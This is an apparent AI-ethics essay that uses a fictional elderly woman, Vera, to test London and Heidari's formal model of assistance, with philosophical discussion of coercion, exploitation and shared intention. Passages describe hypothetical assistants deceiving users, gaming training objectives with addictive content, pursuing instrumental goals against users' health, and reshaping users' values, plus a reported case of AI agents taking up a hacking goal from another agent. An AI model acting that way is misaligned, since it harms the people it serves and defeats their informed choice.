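# Assistance, coercion and domination when an AI system and its user share a goal

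## Why a shared goal does not settle whether someone is being helped

An AI assistant is a program that plans and carries out tasks for a person, such as booking a table, ordering groceries or reminding someone to take her pills. Most people judge such a program by whether it gets them what they wanted. Philosophers tend to ask more of a human helper, since a helper can work towards what someone wants and still bully, lie to or use her. Researchers in AI ethics now ask whether this is also true of machines, and how to distinguish helping someone from merely pursuing her goal in terms precise enough for developers to use.

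In a fictional case, Vera is 78 and wants to keep living in her own flat. A home assistant (a speaker, some sensors, and a program that can phone people and order things) also works to keep her there. It reminds her about her pills, reorders food before it runs out and calls a neighbour if she falls. The case has four versions, and on an ordinary day the assistant does the same things in each.

- Version A: the assistant works to keep Vera at home because living there matters to her.
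- Version B: it does so because her son wants her safe, and he thinks she is safest in the flat.
- Version C: it does so because the vendor earns a fee for every month she stays.
- Version D: as in A, except that the vendor can change or withdraw the system at any time, and Vera has no say.

The goal is the outcome someone pursues, in this case for Vera to live at home. The reason is what makes that outcome worth pursuing to whoever pursues it. Versions A, B and C share a goal but differ in the reason. Version D has the same goal and reason as A, and differs only in the power the vendor holds.

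Some definitions of assistance require only a shared goal. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) object to one such definition, by Newman and colleagues, in which a human and a robot work together towards a goal that the human has set. They argue that this definition allows trivial goals and puts no limits on the means. They instead propose a formal model of assistance based on what a person is able to do and be, and claim that it can be used to distinguish assistance from cases in which system and user pursue the same goal for morally bad reasons.

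*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness assistant that claims to serve the user's health. It does so, but either alongside the aim of keeping the user engaged with the product or as a means to that aim.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise way to describe an agent's reasons. On its first and simplest definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants but wouldn't if they were going to grow anyway. She then intends to make them grow by watering them.

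The same test works on version C, where the vendor profits from Vera's staying at home. It compares helping her with doing nothing, leaving aside what the help costs. If the vendor were sure of its fee either way, doing nothing would be just as good for it, so it intends the fee. If Vera were sure to stay without help, doing nothing would again be just as good, because the fee follows from the stay, so the vendor intends the stay too. Ward and colleagues want this result, since they count the means to an end as intended along with the end. The stay is the means and the fee is the end, because a vendor with a guaranteed fee has no further use for the stay, whereas one with a guaranteed stay still wants the fee. In version A, by contrast, guaranteeing the fee would change nothing.

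People can also act for several reasons at once. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she could have only one of the three. Real vendors and sons probably have mixed reasons too, so the four versions of Vera are simpler than real cases.

### Three things "the system's reason" can mean

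When someone says the assistant helps Vera "because" of something, "because" can refer to what some person wants from the system, what developers trained it to do, or something inside the system.

A deployer is the person or company that builds, buys or sets up an AI system and whose purposes it may serve. For Gabriel and colleagues, a system's function is roughly what its developers intend it to do. A system can have a purpose in this sense without being an agent. A stairlift has one, and Vera's son might buy a stairlift for the same reason he buys the assistant. A system can also have more than one purpose. If the vendor built the device for revenue and the son bought it for safety, versions B and C are both true of the same device.

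The training objective is the score that training pushes a system to raise. London and Heidari use a similar definition when they take an AI system's goals to be the set of tasks it has been trained to perform. Giving the user what she wants may raise the score even if other behaviour would raise it just as much. Ward and colleagues adapt an example of a video recommender that scores one point if the user watches and nothing if she does not. She watches whatever matches her taste, but she also watches anything addictive, so the recommender can earn the full score either by learning her taste or by serving addictive material every time. Similarly, an assistant trained to maximise Vera's months at home could score equally well by making the flat pleasant or by making every alternative sound dreadful. Here too, a system need not be an agent to have a goal in this sense, since a spam filter has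 a training objective.

A represented goal, by contrast, is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and guides what the system does. Nobody may have chosen that goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that once people impose an end on a system through training and put it in a changeable environment, it can start to pursue other things that serve that end, even if no designer specified them. The standard example is acquiring resources. Vera's assistant might come to discourage hospital check-ups if hospital stays tended to lead to a care home.

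Only this last meaning requires the system to be an agent, and perhaps only a minimal one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree across seven capacities, including representing the environment, directing resources at a goal, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, since it has a modest share of these capacities. They list smart-home assistants among the agents that perceive the physical world but act mainly through digital channels. Gabriel and colleagues also call assistants agents, and add that this does not attribute beliefs and desires to them.

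Experiments can partly answer whether current systems contain represented goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such goals in a language model that writes code. They count an internal state as a goal if it appears before the action begins, lasts while the action goes on, and can be realised by different means in different surroundings. They gave the model lists of two to four small programming tasks and searched its internal signals for the next task on the list. They found it in the output of 122 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. A readout from these heads, taken three tokens (word fragments) before the relevant code began, correctly described at least part of the coming task about 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the signal into a program in another programming language, the model carried out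 the same operation there in up to 96% of cases.

That is good evidence of goals in a functional sense, in one narrow setting. But the tasks came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues favour the explanation that the model repeatedly recovers the goal from the instructions, compares it with the code so far and continues with what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward. A reason for doing the tasks would have to explain why they are worth doing, and the experiment does not address that.

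Sceptics will say this was to be expected. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) denies that AI systems have any meaningful agency, arguing that their purposes come from outside and that they have no intentions or internal representations. The claim about representations is hard to reconcile with the coding experiment, but the experiment does not refute the claim about outside purposes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) dismisses the idea that goals belong solely to the human operator, calling it an old reflex. Its example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site, a goal supplied by another AI agent rather than a human. So a purpose that comes from outside an AI system need not come directly from a person.

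A more basic question is whether AI systems have goals at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that calling a system goal-directed only reports how well a formal model fits it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), by contrast, allows that a system that merely minimises an error score could, as a by-product, develop internal states that function as beliefs. Either way, researchers have no established method for attributing goals to language model agents, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a language model navigating a grid and concludes that observing behaviour is not enough.

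Versions B, C and D of Vera's case can be judged without settling whether a machine can care about her. In version B the reason is her son's, in version C it is the vendor's, and in version D any problem comes from the vendor's power. Version A is harder, because London and Heidari describe assistance as a relationship in which the helper values someone's plans out of concern for her. A machine may have no such concern. Chai and Railton think that chatbots only simulate supportiveness, in a shallow, behavioural way. The safest reading of version A is therefore that whoever built and set up the assistant did so for Vera's sake, and trained it to respond to what she values.

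### Five wrongs, with Vera as the example

Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by threatening to make her worse off if she refuses. Suppose Vera's son says he will stop paying for her cleaner unless she keeps the assistant switched on. He has threatened her, even though she wanted to live at home before he said it and still does.

Deception here means causing someone to believe something false in order to steer her choice. The assistant might tell Vera that the sheltered housing round the corner is full when it has two empty flats. London and Heidari describe this tactic of hiding an option from someone so that she will not take it. With AI systems, it can be unclear who the deceiver is. Gabriel and colleagues point out that language models make up plausible falsehoods, so an assistant can leave Vera with a false belief even though neither it nor anyone else intended to.

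Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for her own good. For example, the assistant locks the front door at dusk because Vera might fall on the stairs. London and Heidari give a less obvious example, in which someone installs a monitoring system for an older adult because he values her safety above her privacy, though she would put privacy first. They allow that paternalism is sometimes justified.

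Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own gain or a third party's. Vera breaks her hip and cannot manage a week without the assistant, and the vendor triples the fee. She pays because she would rather do that than move, but her preference does not make the price fair. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, a stranger sells water at a very high price to a man dying of thirst in the desert. Both end up better off, but the stranger has still exploited him.

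Domination has two definitions. London and Heidari define it as steering someone without regard to her values. The vendor would do this if it tuned the assistant's small talk to keep Vera from seriously thinking about moving, whatever she might come to want. The other definition is having power over someone that she does not control, even if nobody ever uses it. Version D already fits the second definition.

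Each of the other variations adds a threat, a lie, a locked door, a price rise or a campaign of small talk to the story. Versions B and C add nothing like that. The son wants his mother safe and has not yet interfered with anything, and the vendor collects a fee that may be fair.

One could still object to version C. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a duty to act in another's interest, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of this kind. A conflict of interest would then breach the duty of loyalty even if it did no harm. Feedback that tracks the user's benefit creates no conflict, so much would depend on whether months at home really measure how well Vera is doing. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), conversational AI currently has no legal fiduciary duty to its users, and an assistant could put an advertiser's interests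 before theirs without their knowledge.

Vera's case therefore leaves two questions. The first is the moral question of what makes versions B, C and D worse for her than version A, if anything does. A helper's motives may never matter in themselves, so that B and C are only riskier, and power that nobody uses may not be a wrong. The second is whether a formal model can represent the difference. London and Heidari's model compares what a person can do and be before an interaction with what she can do and be after it. As the story stands, Vera can do and be the same things in all four versions, and the comparison has no obvious place for the son's worry, the monthly fee or the vendor's power to switch the system off.

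## A formal model of assistance based on what a person can do and be

London and Heidari start from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. People who take this approach judge how someone's life is going by what she is able to do and be, not only by what she ends up doing. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain why with a standard example. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat, and we would miss that difference if we looked only at what they ate.

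London and Heidari's model contains two necessary conditions for a morally permissible interaction and two sufficient conditions for meaningful benefit, according to the abstract shared by the 2023 preprint and the 2024 paper in *Minds and Machines*. The preprint gives all four conditions in symbols, along with a weaker notion of benefit.

### From resources to options

The model starts with a person's resources, written x, such as her housing, her money, and the books she owns or can borrow. An AI system is also a resource if she can get access to it, and so is information, such as knowing how to use the system. She can turn some resources into others, for example by spending her savings on an assistant, so the model includes the set X of all the bundles of resources she could obtain.

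What she can do with a resource depends on her own characteristics, c. A two-storey house is safe for someone with strong legs but becomes dangerous as her legs weaken. What she can do also depends on social conditions, s, which cover both infrastructure and norms. London and Heidari added s to Sen's notation. If all the libraries are in big cities and the roads are bad, someone in a village can't easily borrow books, however well she reads. Ratti and Graves make the same point with a bicycle, which greatly widens what a person can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert.

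The same resources also allow different uses. Vera can spend a free afternoon and a bus fare on the library or on lunch with a friend. Each such pattern of use is a function f, and F is the set of patterns open to her. Together these give her functionings, the things she does or is:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is a list, so a single b can describe a whole way of living: she lives at home, eats properly, reads in the evenings and sees friends twice a week. Her option set Q contains every such list that she could bring about:

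Q = {b ∈ B : b = f(x; s, c) for some x ∈ X and some f ∈ F}

B is the space of all ways of living that are relevant to some plausible life plan. When choosing, Vera can pick x and f but has to take c and s as they are.

London and Heidari define an interaction as anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s, which produces a new option set, Q′. An assistant that reorders food changes Vera's resources, and a machine that helped her regain strength in her legs would change c.

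### Basic needs and the person's own values

London and Heidari assess freedom from two perspectives rather than by the size of Q, because a longer list of options isn't necessarily better.

One is whether the options meet basic needs. They use Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which include life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, play and control over one's environment. A function r gives the level of access to each capability that comes with a way of living, and θ is the list of minimum levels. The subset Q* contains the options that reach every minimum:

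Q* = {b ∈ Q : r(b) ⪰ θ}

The sign ⪰ means "at least as high on every item in the list". The minimums depend on c, because some profound disabilities put certain levels out of reach, but they don't depend on a person's wealth or the society she lives in. Ratti and Graves remark that Nussbaum's own threshold is unclear, and London and Heidari don't give numbers for the minimums either.

The other perspective is the person's own. Her life plan consists of her considered goals and values, and a valuation v scores each option on several dimensions of that plan. London and Heidari keep v apart from u, which stands for any other preferences she might choose by, such as a passing craving or a taste in pencils. One option beats another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one, written v(b′) ≻ v(b). (Economists call this Pareto dominance.) The best options are those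 that nothing else in Q beats:

M(Q, v) = {b ∈ Q : no b′ ∈ Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b)}

Suppose two things matter in Vera's life plan, independence and company, and she scores each option out of ten on both, in that order. Living at home gets (6, 3), sheltered housing (3, 7) and her son's house (2, 5). Her son's house is not in M, because sheltered housing beats it on both counts. Home and sheltered housing are both in M, because each beats the other on one count. London and Heidari give a similar two-number example, with career and family life, but warn that they don't recommend such crude ratings.

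Sen's version of v gives each option a single number. London and Heidari object that this assumes that every part of a life can be measured on one scale, and that trading any part for any other is acceptable in principle. Some Kantian philosophers deny the second assumption because they think respect for persons rules out treating certain interests as exchangeable. The model still covers someone who values everything on one scale, whose v has only one dimension.

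If Vera's two scores were combined into a single number, the best option would depend on how they were weighted, and she may never have settled on weights. If she added the scores equally, home would get 9, sheltered housing 10 and her son's house 7, so sheltered housing would be the only best option. If she counted independence double, the totals would be 15, 13 and 9, and home would be the only best option. Keeping the scores separate leaves both home and sheltered housing in M, so Vera can choose between them herself.

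### Two conditions for a permissible interaction

Condition 1 protects the basic minimum. If Q* contained anything before the interaction, it must still contain something afterwards:

Q*′ ≠ ∅

This minimum is easy to meet, since an interaction could cut Vera's acceptable ways of living from a hundred to one and still satisfy it. London and Heidari set it low deliberately, because it isn't meant to measure well-being and people may reasonably give up some options in return for something else. If Q* was already empty, they require only that the interaction not reduce the person's basic capabilities further.

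Condition 2 protects the life plan. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", it reads:

∀b ∈ M(Q, v) ∃b′ ∈ Q′ : v(b′) ⪰ v(b)

So each of the person's best options must either remain available or have a replacement that is at least as good on every dimension. Suppose Vera's son installs the assistant, which raises living at home to (8, 4), but also takes her off the waiting list for sheltered housing. She can now live at home, with or without the assistant, or with her son. None of these options offers as much company as sheltered housing, which scored 7, so he has violated Condition 2. The loss wouldn't show in her total scores, because 8 + 4 is more than 3 + 7.

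For most people who are neither poor nor oppressed, London and Heidari expect the best options to lie inside Q*, since most life plans depend on basic capabilities. But a person's best option can lie outside it. Vera might want to stay in her flat even after the stairs have become so dangerous that she falls below the minimum for bodily health. As long as she could live somewhere safe, London and Heidari treat her choice to stay as part of her own conception of a good life. They object when someone has no safe alternative, and they allow that society may forbid some very dangerous choices.

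Condition 2 is much more demanding than Condition 1, and probably too demanding. If another pensioner rents the last sheltered flat, Vera loses (3, 7) and nothing replaces it. On a literal reading, the condition forbids renting the flat, though hardly anyone would say the other pensioner has wronged her. London and Heidari leave the ranking of different people's claims to a theory of justice. Until someone supplies such a ranking, Condition 2 forbids much ordinary competition for houses, jobs and university places.

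### Weak benefit and two kinds of assistance

An interaction can be permissible without doing anyone any good. Definition 3 sets out the weakest kind of benefit, in which the option set improves by the person's everyday preferences u:

∀b ∈ Q ∃b′ ∈ Q′ : u(b′) ⪰ u(b), and ∃b ∈ Q ∃b′ ∈ Q′ : u(b′) ≻ u(b)

London and Heidari's example is a voice-controlled speaker that lets a user play music without picking up her phone. This is a benefit, but for many people it does not advance their life plan. Almost any product that somebody is willing to buy provides this kind of benefit to somebody, and London and Heidari worry that buyers will mistake it for something more important.

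The formula is weaker than London and Heidari can have intended, because doing nothing satisfies it as long as the person already prefers one of her options to another. Suppose Q′ is the same as Q. The first half of the formula holds because every option is as good as itself. The second half holds if b is Vera's son's house and b′ is sheltered housing, assuming that her everyday preferences agree with her considered ones about these two. By the formula, Vera has then received a weak benefit even though nothing has changed. London and Heidari's explanation in words excludes this case, because it describes an improvement as either adding to a set or replacing what is lost with something strictly better.

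Meaningful benefit, which they also call assistance, comes in two kinds. Definition 4 covers improvements in basic capabilities. It has the same form, with Q* in place of Q and r in place of u:

∀b ∈ Q* ∃b′ ∈ Q*′ : r(b′) ⪰ r(b), and ∃b ∈ Q* ∃b′ ∈ Q*′ : r(b′) ≻ r(b)

In the preprint, the two comparison signs have a subscript θ because the comparison must give weight to whether a person gets over a threshold. The examples are mostly emergencies, such as an earthquake, after which an AI system might locate people under collapsed buildings or plan routes for supplies.

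For London and Heidari, the most important benefits of this kind lift someone over a threshold that she could not reach before. Before the help arrives, she has no option that meets every minimum, so her Q* is empty. The second half of the formula then fails, because it requires a new option that beats an old one in Q*, and Q* had no old options. Read literally, Definition 4 therefore excludes the people it is most meant to cover. This is easy to fix by also counting help as assistance when it takes Q* from empty to non-empty.

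Definition 5 covers help with a person's life plan, and it is the one that fits Vera. The interaction has to change Q and satisfy both parts of this formula:

∀b ∈ M(Q, v) ∃b′ ∈ Q′ : v(b′) ⪰ v(b), and ∃b ∈ M(Q, v) ∃b′ ∈ Q′ : v(b′) ≻ v(b)

The subscript θ also appears in Definition 5, but the preprint doesn't explain how thresholds on basic capabilities apply to scores on a life plan. Without the subscript, the first half of the definition is Condition 2, and the second half adds that at least one of the best options must be replaced by a better one. London and Heidari likewise say that Condition 2 prohibits making M worse, while Definition 5 requires making it better.

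One of their examples is close to Vera's case. An older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline finds it harder to plan meals, keep to a budget and avoid buying the same things twice. A system that helps with these tasks can count as assistance whether she loves cooking or only needs to eat in order to stay independent.

Now add the assistant to Vera's options without taking anything away.

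| Option | Independence | Company | In M before? | In M after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 6 | 3 | yes | no |
| Sheltered housing | 3 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Son's house | 2 | 5 | no | no |
| Home with assistant | 8 | 4 | not available | yes |

Home with the assistant is better than home without it on both dimensions, and sheltered housing is still available. Both halves of the formula therefore hold, so the assistant assists her. Definition 5 also avoids the problem with Definition 3, because it starts from the best options rather than from all of them. If nothing changes, no element of Q is better than a member of M.

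It has a different fault. The formula is narrower than the explanation that goes with it. London and Heidari write that an interaction qualifies if it introduces a new way of enacting the person's life plan without reducing the alternatives. Suppose a friend offers Vera a room, and she scores it (5, 5). Neither home nor sheltered housing beats the room, so it joins them in M. But the room doesn't beat either of them, so the second half of the formula fails and the friend doesn't count as having assisted her. The explanation in words seems the better definition, since most people would say that a friend who gives Vera a third good choice has helped her.

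### Why the helper's reasons drop out

None of these faults affects the comparison between the versions of Vera's case. Whether an interaction meets Conditions 1 and 2 and Definitions 3 to 5 depends only on the person's options before and after it, the basic minimums, and the person's preferences and values. Vera's options, needs and values are the same whether the assistant keeps her at home for her own sake (version A), for her son's peace of mind (B) or for the vendor's fee (C). So if version A is permissible and assistive, versions B and C are too. Changing her scores in the same way in every version wouldn't alter this. Version D, in which the vendor can withdraw the system at will, gets the same verdict as long as the vendor doesn't interfere.

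The abstract describes the conditions for meaningful benefit as sufficient, which counts against the partial defence that Definition 5 is only one requirement for assistance among several. Conditions 1 and 2 are only necessary for an interaction to be permissible, so version C could meet both and still be wrong for some reason outside the formulas.

The same limitation can make an innocent act look as bad as a malicious one. In the earlier example, the other pensioner rents the last sheltered flat because she needs somewhere to live. If the vendor instead rented it and left it empty so that Vera stayed a customer, Vera would lose the same option. Both acts violate Condition 2 equally, although most people would blame only the vendor.

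London and Heidari claim that their model distinguishes assistance from pursuing the same goal for morally problematic reasons, but they draw this distinction only in their prose. Their accounts of assistance, paternalism, exploitation and domination all refer to the aims of the helper or wrongdoer, which no symbol in the model represents. When they state the difference formally, they say that assistance improves M and that the wrongs shrink or worsen it. M improves in versions B and C, so this formal difference does not separate those versions from assistance.

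Their claim is still partly right. The conditions rule out a helper who shares the person's goal but pursues it at the expense of her other good options, as Vera's son did when he took her off the waiting list. Newman and colleagues' definition would not rule him out, because it requires only a shared goal. Bad reasons also often lead people to use bad means, and the model can detect how those means affect what a person can do and be.

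A defender could also try to include the helper's reasons in the functionings. Vera might value being helped by people who care about her, in which case versions A and C no longer offer her the same way of living. London and Heidari treat unfair exploitation similarly. They hold that the basic capability for affiliation requires others to treat a person as an equal and not purely as an instrument for their benefit, so unfair treatment violates Condition 1.

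This helps only in some cases. Give Vera a third score, for being cared about, and suppose that living at home without the assistant gets a 2. If the vendor's motives add nothing, version C gets (8, 4, 2), which is better than the (6, 3, 2) she has without the assistant, so version C is still assistance. The verdict changes only if help from a profit-seeking vendor leaves her feeling less cared about than no help at all. And if Vera doesn't mind the vendor's motives, the third score makes no difference and the versions are the same again. The third score therefore measures how much Vera minds the reasons behind her help, not whether those reasons are bad. For affiliation, someone would have to decide when a vendor who profits from a service treats the customer purely as an instrument, because r only records that judgment.

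### What the model holds fixed

London and Heidari acknowledge several other limits. They aim to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. They do not intend anyone to turn the model into code that checks systems automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems for anyone who tries. This restriction is sensible, given what would happen if a programmer implemented Definitions 3 and 4 as written.

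They also depend on the person's options before she chooses, not on what she then does. The assistant therefore benefits Vera even if she never switches it on, just as the person who fasts is better off than the one who starves. This follows from the capability approach, but it means the model can't be used to assess how things turned out for her.

The model is also limited to a single moment. London and Heidari note that the choice of time span is itself an ethical matter, and it can change the model's result. Suppose the vendor gives Vera a free one-month trial of the assistant and then takes it back. If the whole month counts as one interaction, her options are the same at the end as at the start, so no one has helped or wronged her. But if each step counts as a separate interaction, lending her the assistant is assistance, and taking it back wrongs her by violating Condition 2, because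 none of her remaining options is as good as (8, 4).

Finally, they treat v as fixed and leave changing values to later work. This may be the most serious of the limits they admit for an assistant that talks to someone every day. After a year of friendly conversation with the assistant, for example, Vera might stop caring about human company, so that only independence counts. Home with the assistant would then be her single best option, so sheltered housing would no longer be in M, and her son or the vendor could take it away without violating Condition 2. A system could thus satisfy the condition by changing her values, without protecting what she valued before.

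Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, raises a deeper objection that explicitly targets London and Heidari, among others. Assistance requires something to assist with, such as a task, a goal or a life plan, but people make many of their biggest decisions before any of these has settled. Ji draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes aspiration as working towards a value that one doesn't yet fully understand. In one of Ji's examples, a student chooses computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also transforming the junior jobs that the degree used to lead to. The student is still finding out what that future would mean. If v doesn't exist yet, there is no M(Q, v) to improve or protect, and letting v vary over time doesn't solve the problem.

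This applies to older people too. Vera has never lived in sheltered housing, so her 7 for company is a guess, and she may not know how much company matters to her. As the assistant takes over the shopping, then the bills, then the phone calls, staying put becomes a little easier each time. She could end up living at home for good without ever having faced the choice of whether to move. Ji, following the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, calls this drifting, as opposed to opting, in which a person confronts a life-changing choice and makes it her own. Ji adds that people can lose the ability to opt even when they have plenty of options, so inspecting Q would not reveal the loss.

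London and Heidari have a partial answer. The entitlement to a non-empty Q* does not depend on v. They base it on everyone's interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan, and Nussbaum's list includes practical reason. So Condition 1 protects someone whose plan is still forming, but only up to the minimum. Once a person can reach every minimum, London and Heidari say, others should generally assess interactions by their effect on M. Ji's objection applies above the minimum, and Vera is well above it.

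Ji would judge assistance partly by how it affects a person's capacity to understand, revise and take ownership of the future that a system makes salient. Ji offers no way to measure this, so it cannot simply replace v in the formulas. More concretely, the paper recommends that designers keep alternatives visible until a person makes a commitment that she can't reverse. In Vera's case, the assistant could tell her when a sheltered flat comes free and offer to book her a trial week there. She could then base her scores on more than a guess, though the vendor might lose her as a customer.

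## Whether the helper's reasons matter

London and Heidari's formulas don't distinguish between help given for Vera's sake (version A), for her son's peace of mind (B) and for the vendor's fee (C). That is a fault only if the reasons behind help matter, and there is a good case that they don't. Most people who help us do it at least partly for money. A dentist who works to pay his mortgage can fill a tooth as well as one who loves his patients, and few patients would feel wronged if they learned that their dentist was working for the money.

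### Acting together for different reasons

In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman defined cooperation by three features: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support (Hoffman, 2003, *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*). The participants' more detailed plans, or subplans, must also fit together.

Suppose Ann and Ben are going to New York together, Ann to see her sister and Ben for a job interview. They are mutually responsive if each adjusts to what the other does and plans. For example, Ben looks for a later departure when Ann's meeting overruns. They are committed to the joint activity if each intends that they both go, and to mutual support if each is ready to help the other do their part. They can leave the details open for now, but their subplans conflict if Ann intends to drive them both and Ben intends that they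 take the train.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, derives Ben's readiness to help from ordinary rationality rather than from his caring about Ann. Ben intends that they both go, so Ann's going is part of what he intends. Anyone who intends an end but doesn't take the necessary means is irrational, and if Ann can't manage her luggage, carrying it is one of the means. The help may be limited, since Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, requires only a minimal disposition to help, and only when helping isn't too much of a burden.

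Bratman's best-known example shows why a shared goal isn't enough for cooperation. Ann and Ben each intend that they go to New York together, but Ben plans to throw Ann into the boot of his car and drive there. They are going together only in what Bratman calls the "mafia sense". Ben's plan would work just as well if Ann didn't want to go, whereas in a shared intention each person intends the trip to happen partly because of the other's intention. Bratman calls such intentions interlocking.

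He also has a less violent example, in which Ben wants Ann to come of her own accord but tricks her into taking the train when she intends to drive. This time Ann goes because she intends to, but Ben has overridden her subplan to drive instead of trying to fit his own to it.

The problem in both cases is how Ben treats Ann's intentions and plans, and his motives are irrelevant. He might want her in New York for her own good, because her sister is ill and she would regret staying away, but putting her in the boot still wouldn't be cooperation. Bratman also says explicitly that people can share an intention for different reasons. He regards this as an advantage of his account, because it explains how people with very different values can act together.

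Version C can meet all these conditions. The vendor intends Vera to live at home, and to do so because she has decided to. It adjusts the reminders to her mealtimes, fits its deliveries around her plans and helps when she can't manage something. Its reason for doing all this is the fee, just as Ben's reason for travelling is the interview.

Bratman's conditions put some limits on the vendor. In a shared intention, each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's, other things being equal. If Vera decided to move and the vendor kept trying to keep her in the flat, they would no longer share an intention. But Bratman allows this dependence to have a purely practical basis, such as one person being unable to succeed without the other. The vendor might give up only because it can't keep Vera at home against her will. Before that point, it has a strong incentive to keep her from deciding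 to move. Bratman's account doesn't rule out all such pressure, since he accepts that people can share an intention even when one has coerced the other into taking part.

Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, takes this as a reason to separate cooperation from shared intention altogether. On this view, people cooperate if their activities interlock to serve a common purpose and nobody undermines anyone else's agency, for example by coercing or exploiting them. The first condition is weaker than Bratman's, since someone on an assembly line can cooperate with her colleagues and her boss without caring about the firm's profits, or even knowing what her own task contributes. The second condition is more demanding. Two footballers might share the intention to score in a way that lets one of them take most of the glory, but they aren't cooperating if she threatened the other into agreeing.

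Salomone-Sehr's account, like Bratman's, permits self-interested reasons. It also exposes a danger in relying on shared goals, which is that the powerful sometimes create them because they are useful to the powerful. Managers, for example, can encourage employees to care about profits that will never benefit them. A vendor could similarly encourage Vera to think of moving as a defeat, and so help create the goal they then share of keeping her at home.

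Bratman and Salomone-Sehr write about people, and whether a machine can act together with anyone is controversial. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney deny that it can, following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, who thinks joint action requires each participant to be aware of the other's awareness of what they are doing. If a playwright replaces an actor with a program that recites the lines, the performance may be good, but the program has no grasp of a joint aim. In their view, simulating a colleague better wouldn't change this, because the program would still lack consciousness.

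Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, are more permissive. They call it collaboration when a human and a machine share a goal that the human has defined and people have fully anticipated what the machine might do. They call it cooperation when the machine has possibilities that nobody fully anticipated. They count both as weak forms of partnership and reserve "social partnership" for beings who are broadly on a par, such as two people. Vera's assistant would probably be cooperating with her in every version of the story, because the classification doesn't depend on anyone's reasons or on which human defined the goal (her son in version B, the vendor in version C).

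Settling this dispute wouldn't distinguish version A from version C. Even if no machine can share an intention with Vera, the people who run the vendor can, and they can do so for the fee.

### Kant's shopkeeper and the false promise

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price only because honesty is good for business. Even a child can safely buy from him. Kant thinks his conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth. Philosophers often use the example to show that motives matter, and they do affect how much credit the shopkeeper deserves. But Kant doesn't suggest that the shopkeeper has cheated the child or should have acted differently. If the vendor in version C is like him, it deserves no moral credit for looking after Vera, but she has no complaint against it.

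Kant's discussion of false promises is more useful to someone who thinks version C wrongs her. A man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant objects that the lender cannot share the end of this action. In "The Right to Lie" (1986), Christine Korsgaard explains that the lender would say no if she knew his plan, but because she doesn't know it, she has no chance to say yes or no. If she knew and handed over the money anyway, she would be making a gift, not a loan. Coercion also prevents the other person from sharing the end, since it leaves her no real choice about whether to contribute to it.

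Onora O'Neill, in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), likewise asks whether the other person could have consented to or refused the principle behind an action. She adds that treating people as persons also involves giving some support to their own projects, in a way that takes account of who they are as individuals.

Suppose the vendor states in its contract that it earns a fee for every month Vera stays at home. Because she can choose whether to sign, she can share the vendor's end in Korsgaard's sense, much as a passenger can share a taxi driver's end of earning the fare. If the vendor instead pretended to be a charity, Vera would be agreeing to something that wasn't happening, and Korsgaard's objection would apply.

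The demand that the other person be able to share one's end can apply to kind helpers too. If Vera's niece secretly puts sensors in the flat, purely for Vera's sake, Vera can neither agree nor refuse, because she doesn't know about them. This is true however good the niece's reasons are. The demand therefore separates open helpers from secretive ones, and version A and version C could each be either.

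O'Neill's further demand comes closer to distinguishing them, because the vendor in version C supports Vera's plans only to make money. But Kantians don't believe that everyone has to take up everyone else's plans. The vendor could reasonably reply that it sells a service, as the dentist does, and that Vera has friends and family to care about her for her own sake.

A Kantian might still object that this describes the vendor's principle too kindly. Perhaps its real principle is to keep Vera at home as long as that is profitable, whatever the effect on her, and she could hardly agree to that. But on an ordinary day, the vendor behaves the same way whether it acts on this principle or on the innocent one of selling her a service she wants. The two principles lead to different behaviour only when her interests conflict with the vendor's, so the objection depends on what the vendor would do in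 that case.

### Bad reasons for permissible acts

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning. An act's meaning, in his sense, is the significance, for the people involved, of a person's willingness to do it for the reasons they had. He holds that a person's motives usually change an act's meaning without changing its permissibility.

This fits how a conscientious manager at the vendor would decide whether it may keep supplying the assistant. She would ask whether Vera wants it, whether it works, whether the price is fair and whether Vera understands the terms. It would be odd if she also had to ask whether her colleagues were hoping for a profit, because whether they may provide the same service would then depend on how they felt about Vera. This requirement could also be bad for Vera. If version C were wrong because of the reason behind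 it, and the staff couldn't bring themselves to care about her, they would have to withdraw an assistant she likes and relies on.

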